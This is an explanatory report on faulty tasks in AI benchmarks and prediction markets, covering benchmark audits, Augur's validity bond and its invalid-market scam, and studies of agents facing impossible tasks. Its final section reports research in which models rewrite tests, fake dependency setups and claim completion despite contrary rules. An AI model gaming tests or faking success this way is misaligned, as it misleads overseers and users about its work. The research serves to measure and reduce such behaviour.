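| **Total** | **391** | **89** |

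Without the grading-setup and "other" rows, 212 tasks remain, or 29% of the benchmark. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two audits may have flagged different tasks.

Auditing the tasks that a model keeps failing, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too weak, since those let wrong answers pass. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. An AI agent looked for task requirements that each attempt might have missed and wrote a new test for each suspected gap. A test counted only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it and a reviewing agent agreed that the task required the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing attempts were wrong.

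That figure is a share of attempts, so it cannot be compared directly with the rates for tasks. It does suggest that an author should read some passing answers as well as the failures. This need not be very expensive, because attempts at the same task often share a mistake. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, which audits a random selection of attempts and runs any new test on the rest. On three of the benchmarks, it caught 72.4% of the wrong passes for 15.4% of the cost.

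### How two teams repaired their tasks

Dan and colleagues used AI to decide which tasks engineers should review. After an earlier round of automated checks and repairs, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and flagged 161 tasks. They also ran four coding agents on every task and had a model read each failed attempt to decide whether the agent or the task caused the failure. This added another 39 tasks.

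One flagged task came from the security scanner vuls. Two agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The reference solution removed the ".app" ending, although the instructions didn't ask for this.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags, about two hours per flagged task. They applied the rule that the instructions must state any added behaviour a hidden test checks, without revealing how the reference solution achieves it. They corrected the vuls task by adding a sentence about the ending. They removed most tasks whose tests were at fault, because they chose not to rewrite tests to match the instructions or instructions to match wrong tests. In one removed task, the instructions described one type of input and the test supplied another.

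A corrected task could go back into the benchmark only if a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, solved it from the new text alone and the solution passed the hidden tests. This check is demanding, but before releasing any set of tasks, an author can do a simpler version by asking a colleague to attempt a few of them with only the information the AI system will get. It is hard for authors to do this alone because they often take the missing fact for granted.

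Tasks can also develop faults after release. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing computer commands. Its makers had checked the tasks with human review, AI-assisted review and attempts to cheat the tests. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still found problems in 28 of them, and released the repaired set as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Some of the 28 tasks had more than one problem. In 57%, the tests didn't match the instructions. For example, one test required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. In 29%, the problem was the environment, such as too little memory or time. And 43% had stopped working properly because something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website. The tasks in this last group may have been sound when their authors wrote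 them, like a forecasting question that an unexpected event later breaks.

Buchanan and colleagues divided the checking between three AI agents. The first collected the task's files, records of past attempts and user complaints. The second used this evidence to identify a fault and propose a repair. The third challenged the diagnosis and reran the reference solution. Human maintainers made the final decision. Rerunning the reference solution is the simplest part to copy, and an author can have a program do it every week. If the solution used to pass and now fails, something has changed.

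The human decision mattered because some proposed repairs hid the problem without fixing it. For example, loosening a test can let a correct answer pass, but it may also let wrong answers through. Buchanan and colleagues therefore required each repaired test to accept any solution that satisfies the task as written and reject all others. When an outside dependency caused the problem, they removed it or pinned it to one version. When a task had too few resources, they provided at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests needed.

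### How far automated auditors agree with people

Human reviewers confirm most of the problems that AI auditors flag. Wang and colleagues had people check 56 of the major problems their agent reported. The reviewers fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partly correct reports. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agent could also read records of past attempts, they fully confirmed 23 of 25.

The agent also missed real faults. Terminal-Bench's maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 problems, and the agent fully identified 14 of them. Its results depended heavily on whether it could read past attempts at the tasks. On eight benchmarks, only about half of the major problems it reported after reading past attempts had also looked major from the task files alone.

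An author can correct an automated count for both kinds of error by multiplying the number of flags by the share that people confirm, then dividing by the share of known faults that the auditor catches. If an auditor flags 100 tasks, people confirm 73% of its flags and it catches 67% of known faults, the estimate is about 109 faulty tasks. The two errors nearly cancel here, but they may not elsewhere. Both percentages should come from the same kind of task. Wang and colleagues' checks can't be used to correct their 25.7% because their confirmations came from 12 prominent benchmarks, while they measured missed faults on only three.

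Agreement between two AI auditors is weaker evidence than it may seem. Buchanan and colleagues had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex independently classify all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The two agreed closely, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. But when Buchanan and colleagues compared their workflow's flags with the final repairs, only 57.1% of the flags were right (20 of 35), and the workflow had caught 71.4% of the repaired tasks. Even this comparison favors the workflow, because it had helped decide what needed repair.

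The results are better for a single, well-defined fault. Aggarwal and Hu tested their two models on 206 tasks whose status was already known from human reviews and past results. When both models had to agree, they flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and only 4% of the sound ones. One of the models alone would have flagged 18% of the sound tasks. The error rate is probably higher for less clear tasks, because the sound tasks in this sample were clearly sound. Human reviewers had found nothing wrong with their tests, and at least 90% of the leading AI systems had solved them.

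Aggarwal and Hu also checked their flags without relying on anyone's opinion of the wording. They had a model loosen the strict tests, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed, and 61% passed. When they forced the same model to loosen tests on tasks that neither auditor had flagged, only 29% of the failed solutions passed. Some of the gain therefore comes from easier tests alone, but the flags seem to identify tasks where strictness is a real problem.

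Human reviewers sometimes find more faults than machines do. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated screen flagged 286 suspicious tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. AI agents then investigated each one before a researcher made the final decision. OpenAI's separate human reviewers judged more tasks to be broken than this process did. The gap was largest for weak tests, which the reviewers found in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%, as NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports.

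Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks. More than half of the rejected flags were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution. Missed faults were the larger problem. In a final review of the whole set, the team added a missing requirement to 94 tasks, compared with 25 it had corrected because of a confirmed flag. An author who uses an AI auditor should therefore have people check both the tasks it flags and a random sample of those it passes.

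### Who looks for the faults

On a prediction market, traders do much of this checking without anyone hiring them. They can profit by noticing a clause that others have missed, but they mostly look where a lot of money is at stake. Half of all Polymarket markets attract less than about $3,550 in trading over their lifetime. Challenging an outcome requires a bond of around $750, which few people would bother to post for such a small market, so many faults in small markets probably go unrecorded.

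Benchmark users have weaker reasons to look for ill-posed tasks, though some do. Within months of Terminal-Bench 2.0's release, more than 50 user reports of faulty tasks were open. Z.ai, an AI developer, identified problems in 11 tasks and published its own corrected version of the benchmark. Even so, 14 of the tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired had not appeared in earlier audits or reports.

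A report also achieves little if nobody has to act on it. The LessWrong contributor who audited SWE-Bench Pro told its maintainers about the unsolvable tasks and got no reply. Another project later gathered all the public complaints it could find about the benchmark, including those from published audits, and they covered 119 tasks. Dan and colleagues had engineers examine the whole set, and repaired or removed four times as many.

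## Making the author pay for an ill-posed task

An author who loses nothing from a faulty task has little reason to check it before release or repair it afterwards. Augur, an early prediction market launched on the Ethereum blockchain in 2018, tried to change this with a *validity bond*. Anyone could open a market without review, but they had to post the bond and lost it if the market turned out to be ill-posed.

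### How the bond worked

Holders of Augur's token, REP, decided each outcome as reporters. They could choose one of the outcomes the author had listed or "Invalid", Augur's form of annulment. *Reporters*, a checklist for them, called for a ruling of Invalid if a market's title, details, end time and source directly conflicted, if there were strong arguments for several outcomes, or if nobody knew the outcome when the market ended. The author got the bond back unless the ruling was Invalid.

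Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2019) explain in *Augur*, the whitepaper for the platform's second version, that forfeited bonds went into the pool that paid reporters, and none of this money went to the traders whom the bad wording had hurt. Market authors could also charge traders a fee when they cashed out, so a popular market earned its author some money.

An appendix to the whitepaper gives the rule for setting the bond. It kept the first version's target, which was for 1% of markets to be Invalid. If x is the share of markets settled in the previous week that were Invalid, the rule multiplies the bond by:

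50x + 1/2, if x is 1% or less

(100x + 98) / 99, if x is more than 1%

| Share of markets Invalid in the previous week | The bond is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.5% | 0.75 |
| 1% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.04 |
| 10% | 1.09 |
| 100% | 2.00 |

The bond starts at 0.01 ether, Ethereum's currency, and never falls below that. The rule lowers the bond much faster than it raises it. If 5% of markets were Invalid every week, the bond would take about four months to double, and a single week with no Invalid markets would then halve it.

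### Profiting from an invalid market

Augur's first version paid every outcome equally when a market was ruled Invalid. Each share in a three-outcome market paid a third of a dollar (in practice, the equivalent in ether), so a share bought for $0.20 gained about 67%, and one bought for $0.62 lost about 46%. An author could exploit this by deliberately writing a flawed market and holding shares in the unlikely outcomes.

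In the best-known example, traders bet on whether the price of ether at the end of March 2019 would be $0 to $100, $100 to $1,000, or more than $1,000. According to the market's details, the price at the end of March 31 would decide the outcome, but the market expired several hours earlier. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, analysed the scheme as the market expired. By then, the market's trading volume had passed 4,000 ether.

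To run such a scheme, an author creates a market with one very likely outcome and at least one far-fetched one. They then trade with themselves through several accounts. Most Augur markets had little activity, so a modest amount of fake trading could move one to the top of a list sorted by volume. Finally, they offer shares in the likely outcome at a price that looks like a bargain but is higher than what the shares would pay if the market were ruled Invalid.

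Suppose a newcomer pays $0.62 for a share in the middle range. The author puts up the other $0.38 of the dollar that backs each set of shares, and keeps the shares in the two unlikely outcomes.

| Ruling | Newcomer's profit | Author's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 to $1,000 | $0.38 | −$0.38 |
| Either of the other ranges | −$0.62 | $0.62 |
| Invalid | −$0.29 | $0.29 |

If the price is almost certain to end in the middle range, the author profits on average whenever the chance of an Invalid ruling is above 57%, even if they know nothing about ether.

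The scheme could fail. In 2018, a market on which party would control the US House of Representatives after the midterm elections attracted more than $2 million in trading. It closed after the election but before the new House took office, so someone could argue that the Republicans still held control. The reporters settled on the Democrats, as most traders had expected. In The Next Web's *Cryptocurrency platform Augur can't fix 'invalid market' scam without huge update* (2019), Augur co-founder Joey Krug said that the same Ethereum address had created both markets.

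### Why the bond did not deter this

Krug acknowledged that people who created such markets "don't lose much". In BreakerMag's *Core Developer Says Augur's Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam* (2019), he explained that the bond should have risen after Invalid rulings, but a bug prevented this. Augur could not fix the bug without releasing new contracts, the blockchain programs that ran its markets.

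As Binance pointed out, the bond also did not depend on how much traders went on to stake in the market. Even at $1,000 per ether, the whitepaper's minimum bond would have been worth only $10.

Fixing the bug probably wouldn't have been enough. Krug wrote, in posts reproduced in CryptoSlate's *binance uncovers design flaw attack for augur prediction markets*, that one person had made almost all of the deliberately confusing markets. If that person's market is the only Invalid one among 200 that settle in a week, the Invalid share is 0.5%, and the rule cuts the bond by a quarter unless it is already at the minimum. Because the rule depends on how common bad markets are across the platform, it barely reacts to one persistent offender, and when it does raise the bond, honest authors pay more too.

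A simpler check might have worked better. Krug told BreakerMag that "off the top of my head" 95% of the misleading markets had a problem with the expiration date, and a program can easily compare that date with the date of the event. Binance suggested that Augur supply default time zones and units, and require authors to set the settlement time a fixed period after the event. If Krug's estimate was roughly right, the date rule would have prevented most of these markets with almost no extra work for honest authors. Augur's *Market Creation Explained* did advise authors to be careful with dates and to include a time zone, but advice doesn't stop authors who write misleading markets on purpose.

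### Making "Invalid" something to trade

Augur's second version let traders buy and sell shares in the Invalid outcome. The Block's *The new Augur promises to be faster and simpler* (2020) presents this as a response to the scam. According to Augur's *Trading FAQ*, when a market is ruled Invalid, each Invalid share now pays one DAI, a token worth about a dollar, and all other shares pay nothing.

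Under these rules, the ether market's author would have ended up with worthless shares in the two unlikely outcomes. To profit from the flaw, they would have had to buy Invalid shares. Krug expected this buying to expose the scheme, because Augur's interface could detect the bids and hide the market. The price of an Invalid share is also a running estimate of the chance that a question is ill-posed, and neither Metaculus nor Polymarket offers such an estimate.

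The change also lets careful traders insure themselves. Someone who pays $0.62 for the likely outcome and, say, $0.05 for an Invalid share gets a dollar back if the market resolves either way. But a trader who doesn't notice the flaw now loses the whole $0.62 if the market is ruled invalid, instead of $0.29. The remedy therefore moves some of the cost of bad wording from alert traders to inattentive ones. The author doesn't necessarily bear any of it, and could still profit by buying cheap Invalid shares before others spot the flaw. According to Augur's FAQ, its filter may miss some bad markets.

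Peterson and colleagues describe another gap in the validity bond using an invented author, Serena, who names her own website as the market's source and edits it each time reporters reach a decision. Some honest reporters will lose money whatever the final outcome, but Serena forfeits her bond only if that outcome is Invalid.

Augur's developers have since concentrated on a different threat, attackers who buy a majority of its tokens to force a false outcome. In January 2026 they published the design for Augur Lituus, a service that would settle questions for other prediction markets. When a dispute grows large enough, Augur's token splits into a separate version for each possible outcome, and holders must choose one. The versions for false outcomes should become worthless. Lituus would then create and auction new tokens, so an attacker would have to buy a majority twice. The Defiant's *Augur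 Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* reports that this would raise the cost of an attack from about 92% of the total value of the tokens to about 134%.

Augur also tested its existing mechanism live in 2026, after a dispute over a market on NASA's Artemis II moon mission. Token holders had two months to choose a version, according to The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets' Biggest Unanswered Question*.

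The Lituus changes make lying more expensive, but they help little with an ill-posed question, because holders may honestly disagree about which version of the token matches reality. Peterson and colleagues had already conceded that a case like the question on North Korea's missile launch could at worst leave more than one version with value on Augur.

### How large a bond would have to be

A bond deters a dishonest author if it makes the scheme unprofitable on average. Let G be what the author gains from a void, L what they lose if the void fails to happen, v the probability of a void and B the bond. The author loses the bond only if there is a void, so their expected profit is:

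v(G − B) − (1 − v)L

This is negative when:

B > G − L(1 − v)/v

Suppose the author would gain $500 from a void and lose $300 without one, and the chance of a void is 80%. For the author to expect a loss, the bond must exceed 500 − 300 × 0.2/0.8, which is $425. At exactly $425, the author has an 80% chance of making $75 and a 20% chance of losing $300, so the expected profit is zero.

The required bond depends heavily on v, the probability of a void. If a void is almost certain, the bond must be close to the full $500. At 50%, $200 is enough, and below 37.5% the scheme loses money even without a bond. An author who plants a fault can raise v by making the fault more obvious, though an obvious fault is also more likely to scare off traders. A cautious platform would therefore set the bond near G.

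Nobody knows G when a market opens. In the ether example, an author who sells 1,000 shares at $0.62 gains about $287 from an Invalid ruling and loses $380 if the middle range wins. With an 80% chance of Invalid, the bond would have to exceed $192, or about $19,000 if the author sells 100,000 shares. A platform could make the author add to the bond as trading grows, or cap the trading that a given bond supports. It could also choose a payout rule for voided markets that leaves the author nothing to gain, and this calculation would then require no bond.

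### What the bond costs honest authors

An honest author who forfeits a $425 bond for each serious mistake, and makes one in 2% of their questions, would lose an average of $8.50 per question. At 8%, which is roughly the annulment rate on Metaculus, the average loss would be $34. The author also has to tie up $425 until the market settles, which may be the larger obstacle.

Some authors could recover this cost through fees. On a platform like Augur, an author who charges traders a 1% fee would earn $8.50 once traders had cashed out $850. But the author of a Metaculus question earns no fee, and someone who wants a forecast on a local school closure probably won't risk $425 to get one.

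A large bond is also an expensive way to deal with rare offenders, since it may cost honest authors more than it saves traders. If one author in 100 is dishonest, the other 99 would forfeit about $840 on average to stop a scheme that takes $500 from traders when it works. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the forfeited money goes to someone else and a few successful scams can drive traders away from the whole platform.

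It also gives honest authors little reason to take more care. An author who could reduce their error rate from 2% to 1% with an extra hour of checking would save only $4.25 per question. Most people would not do an hour's work for that, even if a mistake could cost traders thousands of dollars.

A flat bond would also change which questions people ask. If voids followed the pattern of Polymarket's disputes, a $425 bond would cost the author of a market settled by a blockchain price feed about 34 cents on average, and the author of one settled by an entertainment reference about $16. Authors would have a good reason to favor questions about the price of bitcoin over questions about wars, treaties or scientific progress, which are harder to define but are often the ones for which people most need a forecast.

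Letting anyone open a market without review creates the opposite problem. Rahman and colleagues note that platforms that allow this can cover niche topics and respond quickly to events, but tend to get more malformed and duplicate questions.

### Softer charges

Metaculus makes authors spend time revising vague questions before the moderators will publish them. This review can catch both honest and deliberate mistakes, and the author loses no money. But it takes up the moderators' time, and authors who would have written a reasonably good question may give up. The review also depends on what the moderators think to look for, and Metaculus' annulment rate shows that they miss many faults.

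Metaculus limits the staff time for settling a question to about 15 minutes, which similarly stops an author from saving effort on the wording and leaving the platform to do the research later. An author can often meet the limit by finding a better source, but some worthwhile questions have no source that staff can check quickly, which is presumably why Metaculus makes exceptions for important ones.

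Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, relies more on reputation. Anyone can open a market there, and its creator normally decides the outcome. Traders can look at how a creator settled earlier markets and avoid those who were careless or biased. This makes it easy to ask small or personal questions that nobody would put through a formal review. The disadvantage is that traders end up predicting how the creator will settle the market. In a market on whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons in 2022, the creator wrote in a comment that, if reports were ambiguous, they might settle at whatever percentage they found reasonable. Anyone betting a large sum therefore had reason to research the creator's views on the war.

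Reputation only deters authors who expect to come back under the same name. It could have helped on Augur, where the person who created the House market apparently used the same address for the ether market. But new Ethereum addresses are free, so an author with a bad record can switch to a new one. A bond works even if the platform never learns who the author is.

A platform can also combine these charges. Rahman and colleagues describe a hybrid in which an author stakes tokens and the market opens immediately, but a later review can remove the market and take some or all of the stake. Binance proposed that Augur's token holders stake their own money on a new market's soundness before it opened. They would then share the cost of a fault with the author and have a reason to read the rules carefully.

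For most platforms, it seems better to start with automatic checks and a short review, and to require a bond only from anonymous authors who can trade in their own markets.

### Is the author the right person to charge?

Contract law offers one argument for charging the author. When a contract has two reasonable meanings and other evidence doesn't settle which one the parties intended, courts may choose the one that is worse for whoever drafted it. Courts apply this rule, called *contra proferentem*, most readily to insurance policies and other standard forms that the customer could not negotiate. The drafter could have made the words clearer. Without the rule, a drafter could also leave a term vague on purpose and pick the more profitable meaning later, much as the author of the ether market did with its two end times.

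The rule of reading ambiguous contract terms against the drafter doesn't carry over directly to prediction markets. The drafter is usually a party to a contract dispute, so the rule determines who wins. When traders disagree about a market's wording, neither side wrote it. A platform that wants to hold the author responsible has to charge the author separately, and it still needs a way to settle the traders' bets.

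Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), a work of law and economics, argues more generally that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody else needs to. When a task is missing information, that person is usually the author. Suppose an author needs ten minutes to compare a coding task's instructions with its tests, and each of 20 teams using a faulty task would spend two hours working out why a correct solution failed. Even if only 2% of tasks have the fault, the check saves the teams a combined average of 48 minutes per task.

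The same argument favors making the answerer pay when the answerer sees the fault first. An author may not be able to know that a website will close next year or that an agent lacks a password, but the agent finds out as soon as it tries to use them. If the author pays for every fault, the answerer has no reason to report one and may even profit by keeping quiet. Before the ether market closed, any trader who noticed the conflicting times could have bought the unlikely outcomes and hoped for an Invalid ruling. The user believed to be the market's author wrote on Reddit, "It is clearly invalid, so why are there still offers up?"

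In US government contracting, a bidder who fails to ask about an obvious ambiguity before bidding generally can't rely afterwards on *contra proferentem*, the rule that ambiguous terms are read against their drafter. The government remains responsible for subtle ambiguities, which a reasonable bidder would miss. A similar division would suit AI tasks. The author would be responsible for faults that an ordinary check before release would have found, unless the answerer noticed the fault, had a way to report it and went ahead anyway.

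### Benchmark builders, training teams and users

Benchmark builders can check their tasks more easily than anyone who uses them, so there is a strong case for making them responsible. A heavy financial charge would still be a mistake, because few people would release a free benchmark if they risked owing so much. Dan and colleagues found faults in the instructions or tests of 212 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and at $425 each the builder would owe about $90,000.

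A smaller payment to whoever first reports a confirmed fault would be more practical. At $50 each, the same faults would cost about $10,600, and outsiders would have a reason to look for them. Unlike Augur's forfeited bonds, the money would reward people for finding problems early. A funder could hold back part of a grant to cover the payments, so researchers wouldn't have to risk their own money. Builders can also apply the drafter's rule when grading, by accepting any solution that fits a reasonable reading of the instructions. In the pylint task, a correct repair would then pass no matter what its author had named the function.

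The conflict of interest on Augur could also arise with AI benchmarks. A company that builds a benchmark may also sell one of the models the benchmark ranks, and it could gain from faults that happen to favour its own model. Outside review matters more in that case, as it does when a market's author can also trade.

Training teams often pay contractors to write tasks, so they can easily charge for an ill-posed task by withholding payment when an audit finds one. The less often a team audits, the larger the penalty has to be. If it audits one task in ten and withholds $200 for each ill-posed task it finds, a contractor loses an average of only $20 for submitting one. If preventing the problem would take an hour of work worth $50, the contractor does better by skipping that work. To change this, the team would have to audit at least a quarter of the tasks or raise the penalty to at least $500.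 Because the team knows who its contractors are, it can also give more work to those with good records.

Contractors may respond by writing only tasks that are easy to define. If their tasks followed the pattern in Wang and colleagues' audit, a flat penalty would cost contractors who write AI safety tasks about three times as much as those who write mathematics tasks. A team that wants both should pay more for the harder kind, or set the penalty by each subject's usual fault rate.

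The team can also find some faults more easily than the contractor can. It sees thousands of attempts at a task, while the contractor may see none, so it can notice from its records when a model earns full reward for plainly incomplete answers. The contractor is better placed to notice that the instructions omit a function name. Charging the contractor for both faults would be unfair and probably not very effective.

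**Users of deployed agents** are authors too, but they already bear much of the cost of an unclear request in wasted time and fees. A further penalty would mostly discourage them from using the agent. The case for the drafter's rule is also weaker here. An insurance company writes thousands of policies with lawyers' help, whereas a user may be typing a request for the first time and may not know which tools the agent has. The agent's developer, by contrast, has seen many similar requests go wrong.

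Users can easily avoid some faults, and agents can easily avoid others. In the earlier example of the sales export, only the user knew which rows counted as duplicates, so it is reasonable for the user to pay for a second attempt if the agent made a sensible guess. But the agent could have discovered within seconds that the database password was missing. If it works for three hours before mentioning this, its developer should bear the cost of those hours. A developer that refunded such failures would have a good reason to make its agents check their access before starting.

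## What AI systems do when a task cannot be done as written

Researchers plant faults, such as a missing password, in sound tasks to measure how often agents report them. Ideally, the agent raises a *flag*, meaning it tells the user the task is ill-posed rather than submitting an answer. It may instead guess what the user meant, work until time runs out, or fake a success.

### When a needed tool is missing

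Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made infeasible tasks by removing tools. They started with four public sets of tasks in which an agent can use only a fixed list of tools, and had three leading models attempt them. If every successful attempt at a task used the same tool, the researchers treated that tool as essential and removed it. This gave them 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible.

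Nine models then attempted these tasks, with instructions to judge first whether each task was feasible and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best but still carried on with 23.5% of the tasks, averaged over the four sets, while Qwen3.5-9B did worst, at 73.9%. Most models did worst on simulated customer service for shops and airlines, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on with 99.1% of tasks. Those tasks take many steps, so an agent may not notice the gap until late.

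The nine models used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure and bill a model's work, when they carried on with an infeasible task and failed as when they stopped early. GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens when it stopped early and about 6,000 when it carried on and failed. At those rates, the tasks it failed to stop on would account for nearly 60% of the tokens it used on infeasible tasks, although they were fewer than a quarter of those tasks. These tasks were short, and the same ratio would matter much more for an agent that works for hours.

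Splitting the work between two models greatly reduced how often they carried on with infeasible tasks. One model planned the task and listed what it required before the other could use any tool. Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of infeasible tasks when it worked alone, but pairs in which it was the planner carried on with only 2.6% to 4.1%. A planner that stopped on every task would score 0%, however, so anyone who copies this design should also count how often the planner raises a *false flag*, meaning a flag on a sound task.

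Some of the supposedly infeasible tasks could be done. Two reviewers examined 283 of them and found that in 5.3% another tool could replace the missing one. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 55 tasks were feasible, and an agent was right to carry on with them. The reviewers considered only the remaining tools, but a task that is missing a calculator is still feasible if the model can do the sum itself.

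Cheng and colleagues report that models completed many of the tasks correctly. In 91 of the 100 such cases they inspected, the model had answered without using any of the required tools, perhaps because it remembered the answer from training. But for all nine models and all four sets, their count of completed tasks exactly equals the number of tasks that model carried on with. That would mean no attempt failed, which contradicts their figures for the cost of failed attempts, so the true number of completions is unclear.

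The stop signal also misses some useful replies. When a tool was missing, the largest Qwen model sometimes suggested outside services the user could try. This counted as carrying on, though a user would probably have understood the problem. The 23.5% is best read as the share of tasks on which GPT-5.5 did not stop as instructed, which is somewhat larger than the share on which it wasted the user's money.

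### When the text and the tests conflict

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) planted contradictions in coding tasks. One version changed a single expected answer so that a test contradicted the task description, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was flawed. No correct solution could pass, so a perfectly behaved model would score 0% and any pass was a sign of *gaming*, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task as described.

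GPT-5 could pass the altered programming tasks only by gaming their tests. On 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified, it passed 76% when one expected answer was changed and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On 103 shorter problems, it passed only 2.9% when one expected answer was changed. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap, because models gamed the SWE-bench tests more often when the original task was easy.

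A pass doesn't always show bad intent. Claude Opus 4.1 defended one of its changes as a way to stay compatible with older software, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task. In ordinary work, tests often contain real requirements that the text leaves out, as in the pylint task. Following the tests can then be a sensible guess, but it was wrong here because the instructions explicitly gave the text priority.

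Prompt wording mattered most on the short problems. On those with contradictory tests, GPT-5 gamed 92% when the prompt asked it to follow the text and pass all the tests, but 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%.

Agents may have gamed the tests partly because they could not really stop. If an agent failed the tests, the surrounding software reported the failure and prompted it to continue. Zhong and colleagues then let agents hand a task to a person if they found an error in it, which ended the attempt at once. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly reduced performance on the original, sound tasks, which is a real drawback if most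 tasks are sound.

Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful gaming, but it made agents worse at the original tasks. An agent that cannot see the tests also cannot notice that they contradict the task's text, so hiding them makes the score harder to game but doesn't help the task's author find the contradiction.

### Instructions, pressure and a way out

That experiment used models from 2025. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven of the contradictory tasks. In 150 runs, none of them made a forbidden change to the tests, even when a message described another agent that had done so without punishment. In another 52 runs, the agents received a false message that a person had authorised the change, and they made it in three. These results look much better than GPT-5's, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable because Zhang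 told the agents about the contradiction at the start and did not count other forms of gaming.

The wording of the instructions also affected whether the task's author would learn of the fault. Under Zhang's own instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 reported the problem to a person in all 53 runs. Under wording adapted from *ImpossibleBench*, which told it to stop, it reported the problem in only 6 of 28 runs. It left the tests alone in every run, but stopping without a report doesn't tell the author what to repair.

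A single sentence in the instructions can also change how a small model reports an impossible task. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a pilot in which Qwen3.5-4B tried to repair small programs with contradictory tests. When its instructions told it to say so if the tests could not all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it claimed to be done in 4 of 12 runs, although each report disclosed the problem. Half of those 12 runs included a warning that reporting failure would block a release. Two of the four claims came from runs with the warning and two from runs without it, but 12 runs are too few to conclude much about pressure in general.

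Instructions were much less effective in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026). Matter asked agents to set up software that needed a package they could not obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if an agent faked the result. Qwen3.5-Plus, running in an existing setup system called SetupX, faked the result in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with one. Some agents quoted the rule in their written reasoning and then broke it, describing the fake as part of the normal setup.

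Matter then built a simpler agent to test each safeguard separately, with 16 runs per model in each condition:

| What the agent received | Faked runs, Qwen3.5-Plus | Faked runs, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general written policy against gaming | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that also named this kind of fake | 14 | 3 |
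| The more specific policy and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| The direct instruction, and a reporting tool that ended the run | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool had no effect on its own because neither model used it. The direct instruction worked much better, but in the 13 runs that Qwen didn't fake, it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. When filing a report ended the run, 15 of 16 runs finished with one. A user would therefore want both, because the instruction prevents most of the faking and letting a report end the run avoids wasted work.

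These safeguards did not transfer easily to existing systems. When Matter added the successful combination to Repo2Run, another setup system, Qwen still faked all 16 runs. Making the reporting tool work like the agent's other tools reduced the number of faked runs only to 13. It fell to zero after Matter replaced Repo2Run's prompt, which strongly emphasised passing the tests, and removed a reminder that followed every step. Matter made both changes together, so it isn't clear which one made the difference. In SetupX, changing the tools' format was enough.

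Agents in these experiments did not wrongly flag a sound repository that Matter included for comparison. That is encouraging, but it was only one repository, and its documentation explained how to set it up.

### When information is missing

An infeasible task usually gives an agent some sign of trouble, such as a missing tool or a failed download, but an underspecified task may look normal. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies underspecified tasks by rewriting 48 sound tasks in six ways, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, one original task asks the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for a "suitable summary" of the file, and the one with a missing goal names the file without saying what to do with it.

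The researchers tested five models with each of four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results. Each combination attempted every version of every task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The graders always applied the original instructions, so an agent succeeded only if it finished the original task and followed the original rules.

| What was wrong with the instructions | Asked the user | Finished | Kept to the rules | Succeeded |
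|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not given | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents asked a question in about 14% of runs, averaged over the six faulty versions. Even when the task had no goal, they asked in fewer than a third of runs. Ambiguous context raised average token use the most, by 69%, probably because agents spent time comparing possible sources.

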